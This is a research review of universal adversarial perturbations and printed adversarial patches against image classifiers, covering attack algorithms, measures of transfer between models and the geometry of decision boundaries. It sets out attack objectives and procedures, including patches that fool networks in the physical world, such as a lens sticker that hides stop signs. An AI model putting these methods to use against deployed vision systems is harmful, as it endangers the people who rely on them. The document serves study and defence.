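# Universal adversarial perturbations and features, and what they reveal about vision networks

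## What universal adversarial perturbations and features are

A universal adversarial perturbation is a fixed pattern of small changes to pixel values that causes a vision network to make errors on most images when added to them. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea for networks that label photographs. Some of these patterns also cause errors in networks that were not used to make them. This worries security researchers because an attacker could prepare a pattern in advance and use it against a system they have never seen. It also raises the question of what separately trained networks have in common that makes them fail on the same pattern.

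### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, for a total of 150,528 numbers. In the usual 8-bit format, each is a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). Many papers divide these values by 255, so a change they write as "10/255" is a change of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale.

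An image classifier maps that list to one label from a fixed set, such as the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activations. The last layer produces one score per category. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network picks the category with the highest probability as the label.

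During training, a loss function measures how little probability the network gave to the correct label. The gradient is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and training moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reversed this procedure by holding the weights fixed and searching for the smallest change to the image that would produce a chosen wrong label. The changes they found were nearly invisible. In their tests on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, the network still labelled about half of the images correctly under random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable. It labelled none correctly under adversarial changes about a sixteenth that size.

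*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why a perturbation's direction matters so much more than its size. Suppose a score is the sum of *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average magnitude *m*, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. If the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε, all the changes push the score the same way, and it moves by ε*mn*. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the changes cancel, and with weights of similar magnitude the score typically moves by only about ε*m*√*n*. For 150,528 inputs, the first pattern has nearly 400 times the effect of the random one, though neither changes any input by more than ε.

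The linear account only approximates deep networks, which are not weighted sums. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found some successful perturbations that point against the gradient at the original image, which a purely linear account would not predict.

### How attackers limit and find a perturbation

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with another, so researchers cap the size of the perturbation, usually measured by one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If only one pixel changes, from (100, 150, 200) to (103, 146, 200), its values change by 3, −4 and 0, so the l-infinity norm is 4 and the l2 norm is 5.

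Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set limits of 10 on the l-infinity norm and 2,000 on the l2 norm, while their images have average norms of about 250 and 50,000. The two limits allow quite different patterns. A pattern that changes all 150,528 values by 10 meets the l-infinity limit, but its l2 norm of about 3,900 is too high. An attacker could turn 20 pixels from black to white under the l2 limit, but not under the l-infinity limit. Neither norm measures visibility exactly. Limits also vary from paper to paper, and a looser limit allows a stronger attack.

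The standard way to find a perturbation within an l-infinity limit is projected gradient descent. It repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

Here x(t) is the image after *t* steps, y is its correct label, L is the loss and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The sign of each value's gradient shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. Each step moves every value by the step size α in that direction, and the projection Π brings any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit. For example, with a limit of 10 and a step size of 2, a pixel value that starts at 120 reaches 130 after five upward steps. A sixth step would bring it to 132, and the projection returns it to 130. A value that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum the image format allows.

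Mądry and colleagues started this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the runs ended at very similar losses even though the perturbations were far apart. From the similar losses, they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The spread of the perturbations also matters to anyone trying to infer how a network works from its failures, because an attack returns only one of many patterns that would have worked about equally well.

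An attacker makes a universal perturbation by updating a single pattern over many images. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) add the current pattern to a batch of images, average the loss over the batch, take a sign step of 0.5 and clip the pattern to a limit of 12. Updates that would help the attack on one image but hurt it on another tend to cancel in the average. The method needs no labels because it attacks an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called its embedding. The loss measures how similar the changed image's embedding is to the original's, and the attacker updates the pattern to reduce that similarity.

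### Four kinds of generality

Only generality across images belongs to the definition of a universal perturbation, but the word "universal" often suggests more.

A pattern generalizes across networks, which is called cross-model transfer, if an attacker computes it on one model (the source) and it causes errors in another (the target). An attack is white-box if the attacker has the target model's weights and gradients, and black-box if not. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they carried over, to some extent, to new images and to new networks. A perturbation can have one of these properties without the other. Szegedy and colleagues fitted each of their perturbations to a single image, and some still transferred between networks.

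*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) lists universal attacks on image segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval, but an attack method that works for several tasks is less general than a single pattern that works for all of them. Huang and colleagues claim to have such a pattern for tasks that include classification, retrieval, captioning and answering questions about images. However, many of the systems that perform these tasks contain an image encoder from the same family, CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with their captions. The pattern may therefore work across tasks partly because the encoders are closely related.

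The remaining kind of generality is across viewing conditions. Unlike a pattern added directly to an image file, a printed pattern has to work despite the effects of the printer and camera and changes in angle, distance and light. A pattern that works across viewing conditions may still fail on other networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested an attack designed mainly for physical use. The attack produced the chosen wrong label in over 98% of cases on three convolutional networks, but in less than 11% on each of the other five undefended networks.

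### Measures of success

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, regardless of which label is correct. Targeted success is the share of images that receive one wrong label chosen in advance, whereas any wrong label counts in an untargeted attack. The relative performance drop is the fraction of the network's score on unperturbed images that the attack removes. It suits tasks such as captioning, where the output is not a single label.

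Suppose a network labels 60 of 100 images correctly. Adding the pattern to every image makes 30 of those 60 labels wrong. Of the 40 images that were already mislabeled, 30 switch to another wrong label and 10 keep the same label. The network now labels 10 of the 100 images "ostrich", the label the attacker wanted.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | Labels that differ from the network's earlier label | 60% |
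| Error rate | Labels that differ from the correct label | 70% |
| Relative performance drop | Lost accuracy over clean accuracy, (60 − 30) / 60 | 50% |
| Targeted success | Labels that match the attacker's choice | 10% |

All four numbers describe the same attack. The error rate looks the most impressive, but it was already 40% on the unmodified images. The top three measures would be equal if the network had labelled every clean image correctly. The term "attack success rate" is ambiguous because Wang and colleagues use it for the error rate, while other papers use it for the relative performance drop.

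### Three senses of "feature"

In everyday use a feature is something a person can name in a picture: a wheel, a beak, a striped texture.

In machine learning, "feature" can also mean any pattern in the input that helps to predict the label, whether or not a person would notice it. This includes non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. Goodfellow and colleagues give a very simple example of a predictive pattern that nobody can name. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. The most damaging perturbation for such a model follows directly from the signs of its weights, and it raised the error rate to 99%. People can't see any connection between that pattern and 3s or 7s.

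Researchers who study the inside of networks use "feature" for a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with 1,000 activations represents each image as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space defines a weighted sum of the activations, and a single unit is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images scoring highest along a random direction resembled one another about as much as the images that most activated a single unit. For one random direction, these images were digits with a loop at the lower left. A layer can also represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

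That result supports looking at directions as well as units, but there is reason to be cautious about concluding more from it. If even a random direction yields pictures with something nameable in common, then being able to name what they share is weak evidence that the network uses that direction for anything.

### What a shared failure could mean

If two networks fail on the same pattern, we can infer that they share something, but the failure alone doesn't tell us what. It could be their internal representations, training data, architecture, or a sensitivity to certain textures or spatial frequencies. One of these can also lead to another, since similar data may produce similar representations.

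If two models misclassify an image, giving the same wrong label is much better evidence of a common cause than giving different ones, because with 1,000 categories there are 999 possible wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tested for this agreement on MNIST by making adversarial images on a deep network and giving them to a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers and so no hidden representation to share with the network. On the images that both got wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. They proposed that networks trained on the same data come to resemble the same linear classifier, but acknowledged that this did not explain every shared mistake.

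To separate the effects of training data and architecture, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves with no image in common. Perturbations made for a network trained on one half caused a 26.2% error rate in a network with different layer sizes trained on the same half, and 5.9% in a network with the same layer sizes trained on the other half. Random noise of similar size caused less than 3%. Enlarging the perturbations by more than half raised the two networks' error rates to 98% and 43%, respectively. Shared data mattered more than shared layer sizes in this comparison, but some transfer remained without any shared images. Both halves contain the same ten digits from the same source, so the test did not remove the similarities between the datasets. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives an example in which two linear models trained on different subsets of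 3s and 7s learn similar weights, so the particular images may matter little.

Larger differences in architecture do seem to reduce transfer. The attacks in *UPSET and ANGRI* (2017) transferred better between networks of similar structure. Wang and colleagues made adversarial images on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image. With one common method, the error rate was 37% to 58% on three other convolutional networks and 14% to 29% on four vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and combine information across them. But the low transfer to transformers could also mean that those particular networks are harder to fool by any method. Differences in training make the comparison even harder to interpret, since newer published weights for the ResNet family, trained with stronger data augmentation, are more robust.

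Networks might share only a sensitivity to texture or frequency. In *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) attribute part of the power of universal perturbations to networks' strong response to high frequencies, meaning fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. They also describe perturbations learned on paintings, cartoons or medical images that fool ImageNet classifiers, so the images used to learn a perturbation need not resemble the target's. This says nothing about which images the source network was trained on. A useful control would be a pattern with the same frequencies, made without using any network's gradient. If it fooled the same networks equally often, there would be little reason to think the optimised pattern had found a specific shared feature.

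The claim about internal representations needs the most evidence. An experimenter would have to show that the pattern pushes activations in corresponding directions in both networks, that blocking those directions restores the correct answers, and that networks with more similar activations share more failures even when data and architecture are held constant. Indirect evidence is easier to find, but it is also easy to read too much into. Wang and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks on intermediate layers consistently transfer better than attacks on the final scores, because intermediate features have more in common across architectures. In their results, however, only one of the three attacks on intermediate layers did better. It averaged 37.7%, while the other two averaged 13.3% and 11.6%, and the two attacks on final scores averaged 14.8% and 14.5%.

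## One perturbation for most images and six networks

In a 2017 paper at the CVPR computer vision conference, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested universal perturbations on six convolutional networks that label ImageNet photographs. They wanted to know whether one small pattern could change the label a network gives to nearly every photograph, and what that would imply about how the network divides the space of images.

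### How the algorithm builds a pattern

They call a pattern *v* universal if it meets two constraints:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P[ k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here x is a natural image picked at random, k(x) is the label the network gives it, and ξ (xi) is the limit on the pattern's size. The number δ (delta) is the share of images the attacker is willing to miss, so δ = 0.2 requires a fooling rate of at least 80%. Neither constraint uses the correct label, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

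The algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images one at a time. It adds the current pattern to the next image and checks the network's label. If the label has already changed, it skips the image. Otherwise it searches for the smallest addition to the pattern that would change the label, using DeepFool, an earlier attack by three of the same authors. DeepFool treats the borders between labels as flat near the image, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The algorithm adds the resulting change to the pattern, then projects the pattern back inside the size limit. Under an l-infinity limit, it clips each value separately, as in projected gradient descent, while under an l2 limit it shrinks the whole pattern in proportion.

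A push that works for one image can stop the pattern from working on an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes through the set. It stops once the pattern fools the network on the required share of the images, and it does not look for the smallest pattern that would do so.

The perturbation also depends on the order of the images. Five random orderings gave five different perturbations for GoogLeNet. They looked alike, but the normalized inner product of any two was at most 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A network therefore has many universal perturbations.

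### Fooling rates within and between networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each pattern on 10,000 training images, about ten per category, and tested it on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. With an l-infinity limit of 10, the fooling rates on the attacked networks ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. Rates on the 10,000 training images were at most 1.9 percentage points higher, so the patterns generalized to new images.

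Under the l2 limit of 2,000, the fooling rates ranged from 82.0% to 90.3%, and the networks ranked differently. VGG-16 was the second hardest to fool under the l-infinity limit but the easiest under the l2 limit, so neither set of rates gives a general ranking of robustness.

The attack also worked with far fewer images. A pattern computed on 500 images, fewer than one per category, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found that newer methods are almost as effective on ResNet-50 with only 100 images, and concluded that universal perturbations depend more on the architecture than on the data. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it varied the attacker's images but not the ImageNet training that produced ResNet-50's weights. The pattern could depend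 as much on what the network learned from that training as on its architecture.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tested each pattern on the other five networks to measure cross-model transfer. Each row below gives the network used to compute the pattern, and each column gives the network tested. The numbers are fooling rates in percent, and the rows are ordered from best to worst average transfer.

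| Source | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 93.7 | 71.8 | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 84.0 | 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 45.5 | 78.9 |

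The VGG-19 pattern fools every other network on at least 53.6% of images, and the VGG-16 pattern does so on at least 55.8%. GoogLeNet's pattern fools the other networks on only 39.2% to 46.2%. Averaged over all 30 pairs of different networks, the fooling rate is about 52%, so these patterns fail on nearly half of the images when the attacker hasn't seen the network. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) nevertheless describes the method as potentially able to "attack any image and any network".

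Transfer rates are highest between networks with similar architectures. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in depth, and each one's pattern fools the other on about 73% of images. For VGG-F and CaffeNet, which both have eight layers, the rates are 72% to 74%. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because transfer between the same two networks can be much higher in one direction. The VGG-16 pattern fools VGG-F on 63.4% of images, while VGG-F's pattern fools VGG-16 on only 42.1%. Some patterns must be stronger than others, or some networks easier to fool.

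The matrix also doesn't show whether two networks gave the same wrong label to the same image. Since all six networks were trained on ImageNet, the matrix can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training data.

Later attacks have improved on these scores. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) reached fooling rates of 91.5% to 98.5% on six convolutional networks, four of them from the original six, under the same limit of 10. On VGG-19, the rate rose from 77.8% to 97.8%. More recent attacks target CLIP encoders as well as classifiers.

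An average fooling rate can also hide large differences between categories. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports an average of 46% on VGG-16 for a different attack. The rate was below 20% for 77 of the 1,000 categories and above 80% for 37.

### Dominant labels

The wrong labels are far from random, even though the attack doesn't target any particular one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with one node per category and an arrow from category *i* to category *j* whenever the pattern made the network label most images of *i* as *j*. The graph had separate pieces, and in each piece most arrows pointed to a single label. Their conference poster shows part of the graph, with labels such as wardrobe, refrigerator, window shade and quilt.

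They suggested that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so that pushing an image in any of many directions moves it into one of those regions, but they didn't measure the regions.

Ye and colleagues offer a different explanation based on neural collapse, in which the last-layer activations of images in the same category become almost identical late in training. Their attack makes a perturbed image's activations as different as possible from the original's, without specifying a target. The perturbed images' activations still gathered around one direction, which would lead the network to give many of them the same label.

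The gathering was observed in activations, and it fits the dominant labels well. Neural collapse is less convincing as its cause. It makes images within a category alike, which could explain why a pattern that fools a network on one photograph of a dog breed also works on the others, but not why it works on teapots and lorries. Ye and colleagues suggest that differences between categories vanish too, but they call this a guess.

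### Correlated boundaries within one network

To explain why universal perturbations exist, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied the decision boundary, the set of points where the network's two highest scores are tied and the label changes. The shortest path from an image to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the smallest perturbation that changes the image's label is a normal to the boundary. It shows which way the boundary faces near that image.

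If the boundary faced in unrelated directions near different images, a universal perturbation could do no better than random noise. Random changes mostly cancel, so in a space of *d* dimensions, noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that most ImageNet images need noise of length about 20,000. Dividing by √d, nearly 400 here, gives a smallest perturbation of about 50. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, measured an average of 64 on AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is around 40 times as long as a perturbation made for one image, but a tenth as long as the random noise needed.

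At a length of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images, while a random vector fooled it on 10%. Other alternatives included the sum of many single-image perturbations and the average ImageNet image, but none fooled the network on more than 45% of images, according to the poster by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

To measure how similar the normals are, they then computed the normal for each of many validation images, scaled each one to length one and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions, ordered by their singular values, which measure how much of the normals each direction accounts for. If every normal pointed the same way, as in a linear classifier with two classes, only one singular value would be above zero. If the normals were random, the values would fall off slowly. On CaffeNet they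 fell off quickly, so relatively few directions account for most of the normals.

A random vector of length 2,000 made only from the first 100 singular vectors fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images not used in this calculation, compared with 10% for a fully random vector. This is good evidence that the boundary near one image predicts the boundary near another. It also explains why the attack needs so few images, since a few hundred normals may be enough to locate the important directions. The universal perturbation fools many more than 38% of images because the algorithm chooses its direction within the subspace rather than at random.

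The test doesn't explain the correlation. If CaffeNet reacted strongly to certain spatial frequencies in every image, its normals would all be rich in those frequencies and would also cluster in a few directions. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* found a similar clustering on MNIST, so the effect isn't limited to CaffeNet or to photographs.

### Flat and curved boundaries

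In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues turned this geometric account into two theorems. Both assume that the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label has the same length for every image, and they use that length as the unit.

One theorem assumes that the boundary is flat near each image and that its normals lie in a subspace of *m* dimensions. A random vector of length ρ in that subspace typically has a component of about ρ/√m along each normal, so it reaches the boundary when ρ is around √m. More exactly, some vector no longer than √(em)/δ, where e is about 2.718, crosses the boundary for a fraction 1 − δ of the images.

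"Succeeds" here means only that either adding the vector or subtracting it changes the label. The theorem can't guarantee more, as a linear classifier with two balanced classes shows. Any vector that pushes one class over the boundary pushes the other further away, so adding the vector fools only half of the images.

The guaranteed length is also too large to explain the experiments. The normals of a linear classifier with 1,000 categories span 999 dimensions, and for δ = 0.2 the formula gives a vector about 260 times as long as the smallest perturbation. The actual ratio for CaffeNet was about 40. In deep networks the normals usually span more dimensions than there are categories, which makes the bound even looser.

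The other theorem allows the boundary to curve. Suppose an image lies inside a disc of radius 10, one unit from the edge, and the label changes outside the disc. If the image moves at right angles to the shortest way out, in either direction, it crosses the edge after √(10² − 9²), or about 4.4 units. It would never cross a straight edge this way. The curvature is positive when the boundary bends around the image like this. If the boundary has positive curvature along the same direction near most images, that direction can serve as a universal perturbation, even if it is at right angles to all the normals.

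If a subspace of *m* dimensions has positive curvature of at least κ in most of its directions, near almost all images, the theorem guarantees a universal perturbation no longer than:

ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

Sharper curvature makes ρ smaller. The proof also provides a recipe, because most random vectors of this length in the subspace will work.

The group tried the recipe on LeNet, a small network, using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. For each of 100 training images, they computed the matrix of second derivatives at the nearest boundary point, which describes how the boundary bends there. They averaged the matrices and kept the directions with the greatest positive curvature. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of unseen images and were a fifth as long as random noise would need to be. The original algorithm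 did about as well but required at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse, which supports the claim that the boundary's curvature matters in addition to the direction it faces.

There is less evidence for ImageNet. The group plotted slices of CaffeNet's boundary and found it strongly curved along a universal perturbation and nearly flat along random directions. However, curvature may not be a separate cause. Jetley and colleagues found that the class scores also change steeply along the most curved directions, and that they could find equally useful directions from DeepFool perturbations without calculating curvature.

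Jetley and colleagues also connected these directions to particular classes. For each class, they looked for the directions in which the boundary between it and all other classes curved most. Adding one such direction, a faint diamond-shaped striping, made a CIFAR-10 network label a deer as a frog. The same striping raised the "frog" score by a similar amount on other images, almost regardless of what they showed. This gives a simple mechanism for dominant labels, in which a fixed pattern adds a roughly fixed amount to one class's score, and that class wins wherever the amount exceeds the original top class's lead over it. However, they demonstrated this effect for directions they had selected by class, and did not trace GoogLeNet's dominant labels back to it.

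### Universal perturbations from hidden layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found universal perturbations without using the decision boundary, by searching for a pattern that disturbs one hidden layer as much as possible. For a small change ε to the image, the layer's activations change by approximately J·ε, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each pixel value. They stacked the Jacobians for 64 images and looked for the ε that maximises the total change while keeping each pixel's change within the limit. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked matrix.

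For one layer of VGG-19, that matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, but the power method avoids storing it. The method starts from an arbitrary pattern and multiplies it by the Jacobian to get the layer's response. It reweights that response and multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian to find which pixels contributed most, then rescales the result and repeats. Under an l-infinity limit, each round keeps only the signs, so every value in the final pattern is plus or minus 10.

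The best patterns fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. Measuring the layer's response with a different norm raised the figure for VGG-19 to about 63%. The method reached 56% with just 16 images, while in the same tests the 2017 algorithm fooled VGG-19 on only about 20% of images when given 128. The 2017 algorithm reaches 77.8% with 10,000 images, so the Jacobian method needs fewer images but has a lower maximum fooling rate.

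The pattern made for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than the patterns made for those networks did. The VGG-19 pattern came from an early pooling layer and consisted of many edge-like lines. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of any architecture learn to detect edges in their early layers, and that a pattern full of false edges disrupts them all.

If Khrulkov and Oseledets are right, two networks could fail on the same pattern without having similar representations of objects or similar boundaries between categories. They made their patterns without locating those boundaries. But a larger disturbance in a layer didn't reliably fool the network more often. A later layer of VGG-19 had a singular value nearly four times as large as an earlier layer's, but its pattern fooled the network on 52% of images, compared with 60% for the earlier layer's pattern.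 They also didn't compare their patterns with edge-like patterns drawn without any network.

### Do different networks share the geometry?

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits the 2017 work with revealing that the decision boundaries of deep networks have common geometric properties. This could refer to similarities between the boundaries near different images in one network, or between the boundaries of different networks. The singular values measure the first kind of similarity directly, at least for CaffeNet. The 2017 work only inferred the second kind, such as between CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, from the transfer matrix, and did not compare the normals of two networks.

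The follow-up paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the subspaces of curved directions for two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and Network-in-Network. Some directions in one subspace lay very close to directions in the other, much closer than for two random subspaces. On ImageNet, they took a direction from CaffeNet's subspace and plotted slices of VGG-16's boundary along it. Most of the slices had positive curvature. They claimed only that networks share the subspace "to some extent", which roughly fits the evidence from two pairs of convolutional networks, with both networks in each pair trained on the same dataset.

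Other measurements give mixed evidence. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared five ImageNet networks and found that, for most images, their gradients were almost at right angles to one another. But the networks' decision boundaries around one photograph lined up well when plotted in a plane containing VGG-16's gradient and a random direction.

The two findings are compatible because gradients can be nearly perpendicular and still lie in a shared subspace. Two random directions within the same 100-dimensional subspace typically have a cosine of only about 0.1, compared with about 0.003 for two random directions in the full space of 150,000 pixel values. To detect a shared subspace, a researcher would have to compare the gradients' cosines with the 0.003 baseline.

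Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted the adversarial directions that pairs of networks share on MNIST. For each image, they looked for as many successful perturbations as possible at right angles to one another. With two fully connected networks, an average of 44 fooled the source model, and 25 of these also fooled the target. With two convolutional networks, the numbers were 15 and 2. Each perturbation was made for a single image, so the counts don't measure universal directions, but they show that the overlap can be large for one pair of networks and very small for another.

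Vision transformers show the clearest limit on transfer. Ye and colleagues made patterns for three transformers from the DeiT family, and these fooled their own networks on 83% to 93% of images. Patterns made for other networks fooled the three transformers on at most 36.8%, and the pattern that reached that rate came from another DeiT model. Patterns from convolutional networks fooled the largest transformer, DeiT-B, on at most 15.1% of images, although DeiT-B's own pattern fooled VGG-16 on 56.7%. Whatever geometry the convolutional networks share, their universal perturbations exploit little of DeiT-B's vulnerability.

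## Printed patches that fool classifiers in the physical world

The universal perturbations of 2017 exist only as changes to an image file. To reproduce one in front of a camera, an attacker would have to alter the light from every part of the scene, including the sky, by a few brightness levels out of 255, and keep each change aligned with the right pixel as the camera moved. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers only part of the view. The attacker can print it in any colour the printer can produce and place it in the scene.

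The printer, the camera and the viewing conditions still distort a printed pattern. From a distance, for example, several of its dots fall on one camera pixel, which averages away fine detail. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) reported in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that universal perturbations were not inherently robust to such changes in preliminary experiments.

An attacker who can touch the camera can put a patch on its lens instead of altering objects in the scene. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) presents a see-through sticker that lays a pattern over the camera's view. The sticker hid 42.27% of stop signs from object detectors, which still found nearly 80% of the other objects.

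### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues made patterns survive the camera by including its distortions in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, maximises:

E[ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, ŷ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and t is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of scale or brightness. E is the average over these transformations. The first term rewards patterns that produce the wrong label under many viewing conditions. The second penalises the visible difference d between the two images, measured after the transformation, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At each step the attacker draws a few transformations at random and follows the average gradient.

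The method also works for solid objects. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel in a picture of an object is roughly a weighted sum of the colours on the object's surface plus a constant. The attacker can therefore calculate how a change to the surface would affect the network's output.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle by Inception v3, and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each from many angles. The network labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in ten. When it didn't give the target label, it often gave a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. The surface pattern had apparently moved the turtle towards a group of related categories, at least in this network.

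They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. This helps explain why a pattern that has to work at many sizes and angles, in any scene, is clearly visible.

### The objective for a patch

The turtle's pattern works from many viewpoints, but only on the turtle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a variant of the same technique to make a patch for any scene. They looked for the patch p that maximises:

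E over x, t and l of [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A transforms the patch by t, which scales and rotates it, and pastes it into image x at location l, replacing the pixels underneath. Averaging over images makes the patch universal, because a pattern that relies on a particular background will do badly on the others. Averaging over locations means the attacker doesn't have to put the patch in a particular part of the picture. Averaging over transformations lets it work at different distances and angles.

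Because the objective averages the logarithm of the target label's probability, it favours a patch that works moderately well everywhere over one that works almost perfectly in half of the scenes and fails in the rest. Suppose one patch gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in one scene and 0.01 in another, while a second patch gives it 0.5 in both. The average probability is 0.5 for both patches, but the average logarithm is −2.3 for the uneven patch and −0.7 for the even one.

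The patch is limited in size but, unlike the 2017 perturbations, can change the pixels it covers by any amount. Brown and colleagues also disguised it, for example as a tie-dye peace sign, and it remained largely effective.

### The toaster patch

Brown and colleagues chose "toaster" as the target class and used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They trained one patch on a single network and tested it on that same network. They trained another on all five and averaged its success across them. For the black-box test, they trained a patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth. The control was an ordinary picture of a toaster. They pasted the patches and the picture at random positions into 400 test images, at a range of sizes.

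All the patches were far more effective than the toaster picture, so the networks weren't just recognizing a toaster added to the scene. The black-box patch had to be much larger than the changes that fool a known network on a single image, because it had to produce one particular label wherever it was placed in any image.

The black-box result shows that patches can transfer between networks, but the networks tested were similar. All five were trained on ImageNet, and two are VGG networks, between which universal perturbations also transferred unusually well. A patch made on four networks also has to exploit something those four have in common, which makes it more likely to work on a fifth. The test doesn't measure how often a patch made on a single network would fool another.

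Brown and colleagues printed the five-network patch on a standard colour printer. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the patch was placed on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box test, because VGG-16 was one of the five networks used to make the patch. The researchers demonstrated the effect in a photograph and a video but did not report a success rate over many scenes. They also tried the printed patch on a phone app whose network they had not used to make it. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

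Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, tested transfer on many more networks, 127 in all, though only digitally. They made ten patches, each for a different target label, using AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together. Each patch covered about 5% of the image. Ordinary networks not used to make the patches gave the target label less often than the three source networks did. But the target often moved up into their top five or ten guesses, so the patch still counted as evidence for the target category.

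Adversarially trained networks, which learn from perturbed images, lost about as much accuracy to the patches as ordinary networks did. But they almost never gave the target label, such as "banana" or "sock", that the patches produced in the source networks.

### Shared representation or salience

Brown and colleagues attribute the patch's effect to salience. A photograph may show several things, but ImageNet gives it only one correct label, so a classifier must learn to pick out the most prominent item. In their account, the patch determines the label because it is more prominent than any real object. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, similarly describe the patch as a "deep net toaster" that overrides the rest of the picture, even if people don't see a toaster.

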